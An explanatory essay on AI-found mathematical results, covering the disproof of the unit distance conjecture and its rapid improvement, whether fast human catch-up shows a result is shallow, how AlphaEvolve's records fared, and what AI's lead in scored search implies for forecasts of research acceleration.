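The abstract of OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* refers to "some fixed δ > 0" without giving a value. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), gave a shorter proof in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, a Princeton mathematician and one of the nine people who wrote the companion paper, then raised δ to 0.014. ScienceAlert dates his result to days after OpenAI's paper, but he had seen the proof before it was public, and OpenAI's announcement on 20 May already mentioned his result as forthcoming, so the AI's exponent was surpassed within a day of publication.

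Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, says that his basic strategy is the same as in OpenAI's proof. He kept the number fields of growing degree, the Golod–Shafarevich construction that supplies them, and the counting argument that finds many numbers of the same size in each field, but he tightened nearly every step. OpenAI's version requires each chosen prime to split completely in every field, and the smallest primes that do so are usually very large. Sawin allowed primes that split only partly, so he could use 2, 3, 5 and other small primes, which give a larger gain. He also used each prime many times (2 has a multiplicity of 50) and replaced the estimate of the losses with a sharper one.

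His final δ is 3.8822/275.055, or about 0.0141. The paper is about as long as OpenAI's original and is a substantial piece of mathematics, but it builds on the AI's proof.

Sawin had written that he hadn't optimised his primes and multiplicities very carefully, and others then improved on his result. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, reached 0.01526 with an evolutionary search of about 23,000 candidates, which took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Emmerich says he isn't a specialist in algebraic number theory. A larger set of primes then gave 0.031, and by June people on the mathematics forum MathOverflow were reporting values above 0.036. Similarly, in the months after Zhang's theorem, people first improved the bound by choosing better numbers for an existing argument.

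### How deep mathematicians think the proof is

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it, and that no earlier AI-generated proof came close. But he had misheard the news and spent an evening believing the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could more easily imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

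He also suggests measuring a proof's depth by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If that list is k binary digits long, an expert without hints can try all 2ᵏ possible lists, so the difficulty is something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints. A ten-digit list would take about a thousand tries, and a thirty-digit list about a billion. A surprising hint should count for more than its length suggests.

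For the unit distance proof, Gowers would start with the hint "look for a counterexample", then suggest generalising Erdős's grid, and then add Sawin's hint to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He has the impression that the full list of hints would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related Erdős problem, on the number of different distances among n points, would need a much longer list, though he says he is "speculating wildly".

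Later work supports the idea that one can split the proof into smaller steps. Tao describes a construction, found with Anthropic's Mythos model, that uses less number theory and gives a bound between Erdős's and OpenAI's. He can easily imagine that someone could have found this construction first and then refined it. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, refutes a strong form of the conjecture in another way, although its exponent still tends to 1. Both constructions also let the degree grow.

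Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, warns that it is always tempting to "look at a completed proof and declare it obvious after the fact". He had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea intimidating because the construction can be set up in so many ways and most such attempts fail.

### The inference as a probability

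How much fast catch-up should change someone's mind depends on how often people quickly catch up with shallow results and how often with deep ones. Suppose someone starts with even odds that an AI result is shallow, and thinks people quickly catch up with 80% of shallow results and 50% of deep ones. Out of 100 shallow and 100 deep results, people would quickly catch up with 80 shallow and 50 deep ones, so a result they caught up with quickly is shallow with probability 80/130, or 62%. If the rate for deep results is only 20%, the probability is 80/100, or 80%. The same calculation gives the probability that a result is shallow if nobody catches up quickly.

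| Catch-up rate, shallow | Catch-up rate, deep | Shallow, if people catch up | Shallow, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

How strongly fast catch-up suggests a shallow discovery depends only on the ratio between how often it follows shallow discoveries and how often it follows deep ones. If those rates are 80% and 50%, and we start with a 50% probability that a discovery was shallow, fast catch-up raises that probability by 12 percentage points, while its absence lowers it by 21. So we learn more when a record survives a serious attempt to beat it than when people beat it quickly.

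The cases suggest a fairly high rate of rapid improvement for deep results. People improved on Zhang's bound, the Croot–Lev–Pach argument and the unit distance proof within weeks. But nobody lowered Strassen's matrix multiplication exponent of 2.81 until 1978, nine years after he published it. Nobody has improved the exponent in the 1984 upper bound for unit distances, and Guth and Katz's bound still stands. Three out of six is hard to reconcile with a rate of 20%, even though this list of famous results is far from a random sample. It also matters that all six results are bounds that somebody could in principle improve, as AI records are, and not proofs that simply answer yes or no.

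The rate of rapid catch-up is less certain for shallow results. Berthold and colleagues needed only weeks to beat some of AlphaEvolve's packings, but they also beat human packings from 2002 and 2012 that had apparently survived because nobody was trying to improve them. Shallow records fall quickly when people work on them but can otherwise last for decades. AI announcements prompt people to try, so 80% is a reasonable guess for shallow AI results that are well publicised. If the rate for deep results is 50%, and a result is equally likely to be shallow or deep at the outset, rapid catch-up raises the probability that it is shallow to 62%, which is only weak evidence.

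Fast catch-ups can't simply be counted as separate pieces of evidence, because most of those in matrix multiplication came from a few people using flip graphs. Suppose fast catch-up has an 80% chance if a result is shallow and a 50% chance if it is deep, and that five results are either all shallow or all deep. Five independent catch-ups would then raise the probability that all five are shallow from 50% to 91%. But if one good tool beats all five records, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

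### Why people catch up with deep results too

Knowing that an improvement exists makes it much easier to find. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks that most of the human effort went into trying to prove it. The news on 20 May showed mathematicians which side to work on and brought more people to the problem. A week later, Senger (2026) released an unfinished paper, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, because of the new interest.

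Sawin explains why experts had little encouragement before then. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the numbers a + bi with numbers from another fixed field and take more and more points. Every such field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters, let alone that a sequence of ever larger fields would help. Someone who knows that the conjecture is false has a reason to keep going despite this.

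People can also build on the published answer, as Kauers and Moosbauer did with AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme and Sawin did with OpenAI's proof. The time they took measures only the last step, so it is a poor guide to the difficulty of the earlier steps, which they didn't have to take.

Both effects raise the catch-up rate more for deep results than for shallow ones, because people would quickly match most shallow results anyway. Suppose that shallow and deep results are equally common, that without these effects people would quickly match 80% of the shallow ones and 20% of the deep ones, and that knowledge and reuse turn half of the failures into successes. The catch-up rates rise to 90% and 60%, and the probability that a quickly matched result is shallow falls from 80% to 60%.

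The other problem is that AI records that still stand get less news coverage than those people beat quickly, because they give journalists no event to report. Suppose people quickly beat 20 out of 100 AI records, and the public hears about all of those but only about 8 of the other 80. Then 20 of the 28 well-known cases, or 71%, involve fast catch-up, although the true rate is 20%. A fair estimate has to count the many AI records that still stand, but leave out the ones nobody has tried to beat, since those don't show how hard it would be.

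### Better evidence than speed

Prior effort is a better guide to depth than the speed of catch-up, provided it is measured in attempts and not years. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, thinks it fair to say that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the unit distance problem. That rules out the simplest version of the easy-gains reading, in which nobody had looked. But if Bloom is right about where the effort went, only a small part of 80 years of work was a search for a counterexample. Bloom writes that to find this one, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, believe that other number fields would help, and know enough class field theory (the part of number theory that supplies the towers of fields) to see that existing theorems would complete the proof. Few people meet all four conditions, so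 even a famous problem can get few attempts of the kind needed to solve it.

Whether people can reach the result from scratch is also relevant. Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist and another of the nine, believes that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample if it had been assembled a month earlier to look for one and had spent as much time on the search as they later spent on the AI's proof. She adds that without the AI's claim, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a group. Her judgement is well informed, but no one can test it now that these experts have read the proof.

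A laboratory can rerun a model that has never seen the answer. OpenAI did this after checking the proof, to measure how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. The nearest equivalent for people would be to publish a result in stages. A laboratory could first announce only that the old record can be beaten, give the new number some weeks later, and then release the scheme or proof. The result would be hard to call deep if other researchers matched it after the first announcement alone, but if they needed the full answer, their speed would show little about its depth.

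Reuse of the idea on other problems is stronger evidence of depth, because an easy gain on a neglected problem rarely helps with anything else. Within three weeks, for example, Jonah Blasiak and six co-workers had used the Croot–Lev–Pach argument to rule out a family of constructions that people had hoped would lead to much faster matrix multiplication.

The technique behind the unit distance proof has also worked on another problem. On 27 May, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved another old Erdős conjecture, this one made with Endre Szemerédi. It said that if you list all the different sums of two members of a set of numbers, and all the different products, at least one list must be nearly as long as possible. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 100 have few different sums but many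 products, while the powers of 2 have few products but many sums. The counterexamples come from number fields whose degree grows with the size of the set, and Tao lists them as another application of the same technique.

Computational Complexity (2026) says that the ideas behind that disproof, which was mostly human work, already existed but the right combination was hard to find. Gowers says much the same about the ideas in the AI's proof. If combining existing ideas in this way makes a result shallow, then some very good human mathematics is shallow too.

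The technique has since been applied to a problem about points and lines in the plane. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) describes an original plan to use fields of high degree to reach an exponent of 4/5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the decisive change, which gave the best possible exponent of 2/3.

Sawin sees serious obstacles to extending the technique to the number of different distances, or to unit distances in three dimensions. Bloom gives a "moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof has taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry, because it shows that number theory is more relevant to the field than they had suspected but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

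AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme does much worse on the same test, since its known descendants are all other 5×5 schemes in characteristic 2.

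## How far ahead of people AI now is in algorithm design

Whether AI results are deep is a separate question from whether AI is ahead of people. A system could hold shallow records for years, and a deep result can be surpassed in a day, as OpenAI's exponent for unit distances was. The apparent size of the lead also depends on the measure used, and there are four reasonable ones.

Holding time is how long an AI-found record stands before someone matches or beats it, and it depends on whether other AI systems count. Margin is the difference between the AI result and the best earlier one. The share of problems improved is the fraction of problems on a list fixed in advance for which AI beat every earlier result. Matching effort is the money, computing or working time that another method needs to reach the same value without starting from the AI's answer.

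These measures can give different results for the same record. AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions beat the earlier one by a single sphere, or 0.17%, the smallest margin possible. By that measure its lead was negligible. But the lead was large in time and in the effort needed to catch up, since the record held for eleven months and neither low-compute sampling nor standard solvers could match it.

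AI agents broke AlphaEvolve's record in April 2026 on EinsteinArena, a website where agents submit solutions to open problems. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that any agent there can download the current best solution and continue from it. According to Together AI, the company behind the site, one agent found an arrangement of 604 spheres that still had tiny overlaps. Over the next 48 hours, several agents shrank the overlaps and then removed them by rounding the coordinates to exact values. The new record is twelve spheres above Ganzhinov's 592, the last record set by a person, so AI's lead over people on this problem has grown.

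### One inequality, passed back and forth

A problem from the AlphaEvolve paper, usually called the second autocorrelation inequality, shows the lead changing hands. Take a function f that is never negative and combine it with itself:

(f∗f)(t) = ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx

If f gives the probabilities of a random number, f∗f gives the probabilities of the sum of two independent draws. With dice, f is flat because every face is equally likely, but the totals of two dice pile up around seven. The problem asks how flat f∗f can be made. The score is

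R = ∫ (f∗f)² / (max(f∗f) × ∫ f∗f)

which can't be more than 1, and would equal 1 only if f∗f had the same height wherever it isn't zero. A flat f gives a tent-shaped f∗f with R = 2/3. Mathematicians wanted to know the constant c, the lowest ceiling that R never exceeds. Any particular f with a high R proves that c is at least that high, so a record here is just a list of step heights that a computer can check.

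In 2002 Greg Martin and Kevin O'Bryant conjectured that c was about 0.8825. Máté Matolcsi and Carlos Vinuesa disproved this in 2009 with a 20-step function that scores 0.8892, though they still believed c was below 1. In May 2025 AlphaEvolve found a 50-step function that scores 0.8962.

About a month later Boyer and Li (2025), in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality*, published a function of 575 steps that scores 0.9016. They write that they found it in November 2024, before they knew of AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve's result was therefore the published record for about five weeks, but by date of discovery it was never the record. Boyer had joined Li through a call for undergraduate research projects. Their program starts with 23 random heights and changes them at random, keeping the best version. It then splits each step into five and improves the result by following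 the slope of the score. Their claim of independence is believable, because the f∗f they found has a similarity of 0.996 to Matolcsi and Vinuesa's, where 1 means identical, and 0.85 to AlphaEvolve's.

In August 2025 Aaron Jaech and Alan Joseph raised the score much further. Their paper, *Further Improvements to the Lower Bound for an Autoconvolution Inequality*, describes a search that improved a large batch of random functions in parallel, adding noise at the beginning and regularly replacing the worst functions with new random ones. The full search typically took under ten minutes on one graphics processor, rented through Google's Colab service, and reached 0.9265. Making the steps four times finer raised the score to 0.9414. They also ran their method with 50 steps, the number AlphaEvolve had used, and got 0.9033. This is about as clean a measurement as exists of the effort needed to match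 an AlphaEvolve record. The same search did badly on two sister inequalities because it kept getting stuck on whichever peak of f∗f was highest, so its speed here is a poor guide to other problems.

Boyer and Li had written that it would be interesting to see whether AlphaEvolve could do better. In November 2025 it reached 0.9610, with 50,000 steps, and none of the later record-holders is a person working without AI. Other AI systems had trouble too. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which trains a language model further while it works on a single problem, reached 0.959 and reported no discovery. In *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) had a language model evolve separate routines for starting, improving and disturbing a solution. Their program reached 0.9512 in roughly 40 hours. It passed AlphaEvolve only after a person modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's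 function, which brought it to 0.9626.

| Date | Record-holder | R | Share of the remaining distance to 1 that the record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | Matolcsi and Vinuesa, 20 steps | 0.8892 | |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 50 steps | 0.8962 | 6% |
| June 2025 | Boyer and Li, 575 steps | 0.9016 | 5% |
| August 2025 | Jaech and Joseph, 2,399 steps | 0.9414 | 40% |
| November 2025 | AlphaEvolve, 50,000 steps | 0.9610 | 33% |
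| February 2026 | ImprovEvolve, with human edits | 0.9626 | 4% |
| March to November 2026 | seven more records, by AI agents and their operators | 0.9637 | 3% |

In this exchange, AlphaEvolve's records lasted about as long as the human ones. AlphaEvolve's two records lasted about one month and three months, and the two human records lasted two and three. The short holding times therefore seem to reflect how many people and machines were working on the problem in those months, and they would be a poor reason to call AlphaEvolve's records shallower than the others.

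The last column uses 1 as the target because Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić proved in November 2026, in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, that R can come as close to 1 as one likes. They treat the step heights as the coefficients of a polynomial P(z), so that heights 1, 2 and 5 become 1 + 2z + 5z². The coefficients of P² are then the values of f∗f at whole numbers, so a flat f∗f requires P² to have long runs of equal coefficients.

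The proof gets these runs from a family of polynomials that begins with 1, (1 + z)/2 and (3 + 2z + 3z²)/8. Twice the first times the third, plus the square of the second, is exactly 1 + z + z². Similar combinations give runs of equal coefficients of any length, and squaring a sum produces these combinations. The construction spaces copies of the polynomials far enough apart that the flat stretches don't overlap after squaring. It also keeps nearly all of the area of f∗f in stretches of almost the same height.

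Under the paper's explicit recipe, a function that provably scores above 0.99 has more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps. Numerical searches could not have found it, however good the AI running them, and the fourth-decimal differences between the 2026 records had little to do with the answer.

Crmarić and colleagues say they found the proof in chats with three OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, between June and November 2026. They call the chats essentially autonomous and credit the models with the polynomial reformulation, the family of polynomials and the choice of parameters. The models also had the mathematicians' own files, including sketches of a construction for a related problem, so it is hard to tell how much guidance they got. Kovač and his co-authors simplified the argument, and the models produced a version that the proof checker Lean has verified. This joint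 work superseded the records that people and AI had taken turns setting over the previous year and a half.

### How many of AlphaEvolve's records still stand

The 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve claimed improvements on thirteen mathematical problems, some of which have more than one version. The table shows who first beat each result.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Better value since | First passed by |
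|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5032 | 1.502862 | other AI systems |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8962 | 1 (exact) | people |
| Third autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.4557 | 1.4546 | AI agents |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.328, from 2019 | people, before AlphaEvolve |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380924 | 0.380868 | other AI systems |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1741 | people |
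| 11 hexagons in a hexagon ↓ | 3.9301 | 3.9245 | people using solvers |
| Distance ratio among 16 points ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | people using solvers |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions ↑ | 593 | 604 | AI agents |
| 26 circles in a square ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | people using solvers |
| Circles in a rectangle | | none found | |
| Smallest triangle, points in a triangle | | none found | |
| Smallest triangle, points in a convex region | | none found | |

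People were the first to beat five of the thirteen AI results, and AI systems were the first to beat four. Another was behind an older human result from the start. The remaining three may still stand. No later improvement on these three was found, but few people may have tried to beat them. Several of the current values come from *A curated collection of optimization constants* (Damek Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao, 2026), a public list of the best known bounds on such numbers, with a log of improvements up to 3 June 2026.

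On problems that reduce to a score, people caught up with AlphaEvolve quickly in mid-2025, and other AI systems have done most of the catching up since. People made at least four of their five improvements within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement. For sums and differences of sets, Robert Gerbicz reached 1.173 within about a week, in May 2025. The AI systems made their improvements from late 2025 onwards.

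Many of the newer margins are so small that the scoring rules matter. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a single open model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the Gemini models behind AlphaEvolve, to pack 26 circles with a total radius of 2.63598308, beating AlphaEvolve by 0.00012. Its checker lets circles overlap by up to a millionth, so a fair comparison means shrinking every radius by that much. This lowers the total by 0.000026, about a fifth of the margin, so the packing still beats AlphaEvolve's. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve's packing, however, is 0.00000025, about a hundredth of that reduction. On the first autocorrelation inequality, Together AI's *EinsteinArena new SOTA* counts an improvement of 0.00000004 as a new record.

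Wang and colleagues also found typos in the scoring function that AlphaEvolve's team published for the third autocorrelation inequality. The typos define a slightly different problem, so Wang and colleagues didn't compare their bound with AlphaEvolve's. The comparison in the table needs the same caution.

The fourteen matrix formats need a separate count, because a record can depend on the kind of numbers in the matrices. Kauers and Wood's 89-multiplication scheme for 4×5×6, for example, seems to beat AlphaEvolve's only in characteristic 2. For 4×4, Dumas and colleagues were still working with 48 multiplications in March 2026. If an AI's matrix scheme goes unbeaten for a long time, that could mean the result was excellent or simply that no better one exists.

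### The share of problems improved

Hexagon packing is a fairer test of this measure than AlphaEvolve's thirteen successes, because its list of problems includes failures. Kravatskiy and colleagues evolved a program to pack 11 hexagons, then ran it unchanged on every number from 11 to 24. They compared the results with the best packings people had collected on Erich Friedman's long-running website and with those Berthold and colleagues had got from standard solvers.

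| Method | Sizes (of 14) where it beat the website's packings |
|---|---|
| AI-evolved program alone | 4 |
| Solvers, with formulations by people | 7 |
| AI-evolved program after three small human edits | 7 |

The program alone matched the old packings on eight sizes and did worse on two. For 23 hexagons it needed an outer side of 5.4848, compared with 5.4286 on the website. The edits replaced one standard optimisation routine with another, softened some penalties and loosened some limits. The edited program matched or narrowly beat the solvers on all seven sizes, and cut the side for 23 hexagons to exactly 5.4.

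People with solvers therefore led AI working alone by seven sizes to four, and an expert with an AI-written program was level with them or slightly ahead. The comparison is imperfect because the solver team reported no value for some sizes and the methods used different amounts of computing, but it is still better evidence about breadth than a list of successes. For the larger set of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most and improved on it for several.

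### When AI overtakes people

In 2026 the order reversed on some famous problems, and people set records that AI then beat. The bound on gaps between primes, which Zhang first set at 70 million, had stood at 246 since 2014. Julia Stadlmann, a mathematician at Oxford, spent about two years combining earlier techniques and lowered it to 240. 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates her result to 31 August. On the morning of 3 September, Axiom Math announced a bound of 212. Hours later, OpenAI announced 186 and credited the proof to GPT-6 Astra.

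The step to 212 looks like the early follow-ups to Zhang. Axiom's system built on Stadlmann's ideas, and according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), mathematicians think 212 is close to what she could have reached herself with more time and computing power. On the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) said she made her improvement without AI and suggested that it was so small because the technique was the new part. 凤凰网 therefore misreads the dates when it says that people took twelve years to get from 246 to 240 and AI took three days to get from 240 to 186.

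OpenAI's 186 may not have been a response to Stadlmann's result. On 22 August, nine days before her result came out, theHigherGeometer passed on a rumour that an AI company had already lowered the bound "significantly" and was holding the result back for marketing. Chip.pl reports that Stadlmann published when she did partly because of talk about OpenAI's work. If the rumour was right, the three days between the two results reflect a release schedule, much as the five weeks that AlphaEvolve's 0.8962 lasted reflect when Boyer and Li got round to publishing.

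Few people would conclude from those three days that Stadlmann's two years of work were shallow, so anyone who draws that conclusion about AlphaTensor from Kauers and Moosbauer's three days ought to explain why the cases differ.

Elliptic curves are a clearer case of AI getting ahead. These are curves of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians study their rational points, where x and y are both fractions. Drawing lines through known rational points produces others. The rank is the number of independent points of infinite order needed to build all the rest, apart from finitely many exceptions. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large, so mathematicians look for curves with the highest rank they can find. Bischoff (2026), in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, reports that it took more than 18 years to raise the record from rank 28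 to rank 29, which happened in August 2024. In September 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find one curve of rank at least 30 and another of at least 31, within a few days.

Anyone who has the equation and the points can use a computer to confirm that the points lie on the curve and are independent. It is harder to say whether the lead should be credited to Claude or to the people using it. Bischoff describes the prompt as relatively simple, but both people know the field well, and nobody has measured how far they would have got in the same days without Claude. The 18 years are a poor comparison because few people search for such curves and none of them worked on it continuously.

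Improvements on prime gaps and elliptic curves show up as better numbers, as they do in algorithm design, but neither is algorithm design in the narrow sense. In matrix multiplication, which is algorithm design, people using flip graph programs were still setting records after AlphaEvolve appeared.

### Announced and verified results

How large AI's lead looks also depends on whether one counts results without independent confirmation. The list by Davis, Ivanisvili and Tao marks bounds that have had only minimal checking. Five of the fourteen entries in its log for February to June 2026 carry that mark, including the exponent of 1.03583 for unit distances. Its maintainers warn that they don't certify any of the bounds as correct. Most entries also name people, who may have used AI heavily or not at all, so using such a list to count AI results against human ones would be partly guesswork.

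Outsiders can't always check a record, because its holder may not have released the solution. In March 2026, according to EinsteinArena's own list, the function behind ImprovEvolve's 0.96258 was not public. The site's agents had reached 0.961206, which beat the best public function, AlphaEvolve's at 0.961021, but not ImprovEvolve's announced score.

The claims that are hardest to check come from companies describing their own systems. Google DeepMind (2026) says that AlphaEvolve has found designs for quantum computing with lower error than conventionally optimised ones, and that these designs have already contributed to experiments. That would be a practical gain, but the size of the lead depends on how hard people had tried to optimise the older designs. The lead is also hard to judge in a second case, which concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run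 between them, and how hard it is to prove that no better split exists. Researchers can show that such proofs are hard to find by constructing certain very well-connected networks that have unusually good splits. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, earlier computer searches had found suitable networks with up to 10 nodes, while AlphaEvolve found them with as many as 163. That sixteenfold increase reflects the difficulty of the search, but progress on the original problem depends on how far the new networks move the bound on how hard such proofs are to find.

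### Comparisons that count working time

AI's clearest advantage may be that it saves experts time. According to the 67-problem study, experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with traditional methods, but setting up a problem that way, without prior knowledge or code, would likely take significantly longer than the few hours it took with AlphaEvolve. On an autocorrelation problem used for testing, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. The small model failed to find the best constructions on a harder problem, so the price rises with difficulty.

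The lead is in cost and breadth, which fits Litt's view that many problems lack only attention. People who built or used the system estimated this lead. They did not measure it in a timed comparison with experts using ordinary solvers.

In Anthropic's best-known comparison of its models with people, a model is given code that trains a small language model and asked to make it run faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and reports that one of its 2026 models made it about 52 times as fast. Because speed-ups multiply, this doesn't make the model thirteen times as good as the person. A 52-fold speed-up is a little less than 4 × 4 × 4, so if a person could repeat the fourfold gain every four to eight hours, they would match the model in about 11 to 23 hours. That estimate is probably too low, because later gains are usually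 harder to find than earlier ones.

Anthropic set the human benchmark in this comparison, and it doesn't show how far an expert would get in a week. The task also rewards skilled use of known techniques, such as better memory layout and parallel computation, so a model can score very highly without inventing an algorithm. AI could therefore have a large lead over people on this task and almost none in finding new multiplication schemes.

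## What the size of the lead means for forecasts of automated research

Forecasters want to know how much AI will speed up research overall, especially AI research, and not just how far it leads on particular tasks. If AI systems find better ways to train AI systems, each generation can help build the next, and some forecasters expect this loop to keep accelerating progress. How AlphaEvolve's record bears on that forecast depends on why people caught up with it so quickly.

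### What each reading implies

If AI mostly took easy gains, its contribution should come quickly and then dry up until a better system arrives. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn this idea into a small model. Both work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In their model, a person and a robot pick apples from the same tree. The person can reach every apple, while the robot works faster for the money but can reach only a share λ of them. After spending h on people and a on robots, the share of apples still on the tree is

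λe^(−ph − qa) + (1 − λ)e^(−ph)

where p and q are the rates at which people and robots find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. Suppose a tree has 100 apples, the robot can reach 30 of them, and it finds apples ten times as fast as a person for the same money.

| Money spent | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by a person alone |
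|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 26 | 18 |
| $3,400 | 29 | 29 |
| $10,000 | 30 | 63 |

The cheapest plan here is to spend the first $1,350 on the robot and everything after that on people. The robot picks 22 apples that would have cost about $2,500 in human work, a one-time saving of about $1,150. After that, each dollar spent on people removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it would have without the robot.

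The forecasters Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve's work inside Google, not its mathematical records, as evidence that AI can improve algorithms that experts have already tuned. They infer that each new generation of AI models will bring a one-time jump, whereas most economic models of automated research predict a lasting acceleration. Because companies release AI models often, many small jumps could still look like a smooth trend. Their estimate of the jump's size is loose, since they say in one place that AI agents in March 2026 could find improvements worth about a week of professional work, and in another about a month.

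If AI results mainly show people where to search, the benefit lasts only as long as people follow them up. AlphaTensor's 5×5 scheme led to better ones because Kauers, Moosbauer and others worked on it. One AI result can lead to several human ones, but the number of people who can do the follow-up limits the total. If an expert needs a week to work through a result and a field has 50 experts, the field can use about 2,500 results a year, however many the AI system finds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on the company's use of its Claude models, describes this kind of limit. It reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much code, and that employees have far more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

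If AI finds early what people would have found anyway, the forecast depends on whether its head start is growing. Suppose AI-assisted research is always six months ahead of where people alone would be. Every result arrives six months sooner, but the field still makes 12 months of progress every 12 months. If the head start widens from six months to nine over a year, the field makes 15 months of progress in 12, which is 1.25 times the rate without AI. To double the rate, the head start would have to grow by a full year every year.

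AI's lead in matrix multiplication did not grow between 2022 and 2025, since AlphaTensor beat the human 5×5 record in its setting while AlphaEvolve only equalled the human record in its own. The lead has probably widened on problems like the second autocorrelation inequality, where AI systems have set nearly all the recent records.

### How much faster scored search can make research

AlphaEvolve speeds up the search for better answers when a computer can score every attempt. Researchers also choose problems, build the scoring, interpret results and persuade colleagues. Let f be the share of research time that goes into scored search, and suppose AI makes that part s times as fast. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − f) + f/s years, so research as a whole goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast, a formula computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

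| Share of research that is scored search | Search 2 times as fast | Search 10 times as fast | Search takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.60 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

If search takes up 10% of research time, even instant search makes research only 1.11 times as fast. At that share, whether AlphaEvolve is brilliant or merely quick would change the forecast very little. The forecast depends far more on the share, which nobody has measured.

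The formula assumes that extra search can't replace any other work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats the strength of such bottlenecks as a separate quantity, alongside the share of research tasks AI performs and its productivity at them. If researchers can partly make up for less thinking with more searching, the ceiling disappears. In the Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use for partial substitution, the total speed-up is s to the power f. Speeding up 10% of the work a hundredfold then gives a total speed-up of 1.58 instead of 1.11, and the figure keeps rising with s.

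The formula also treats f as fixed. But when search becomes easier, people have a reason to restate problems so that a computer can score them, as Tao and Gómez-Serrano did with dozens of problems in mathematics. And the formula counts only how much faster people finish the same work, not the extra work they take on. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so presumably nobody would have done it. Many of AlphaEvolve's records on neglected problems similarly add results that would otherwise not exist, but don't shorten any project that was under way.

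### What a 1% cut in training time is worth

Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini models. According to Novikov and colleagues, it found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, which made that routine 23% faster and cut training time by 1%.

How much time the 1% represents depends on how fast training algorithms improve anyway. A common estimate is threefold a year, which means the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that pace, a 1% cut takes ln(1/0.99)/ln 3 = 0.0091 years, or 3.3 days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects other estimates, some of which cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

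| Estimated improvement per year | What it covers | Progress equal to a 1% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining at small scale | 9.0 days |
| 2.5 times | pretraining at the largest scale | 4.0 days |
| 3 times | pretraining | 3.3 days |
| 3.5 times | all stages | 2.9 days |
| 10 times | all stages | 1.6 days |

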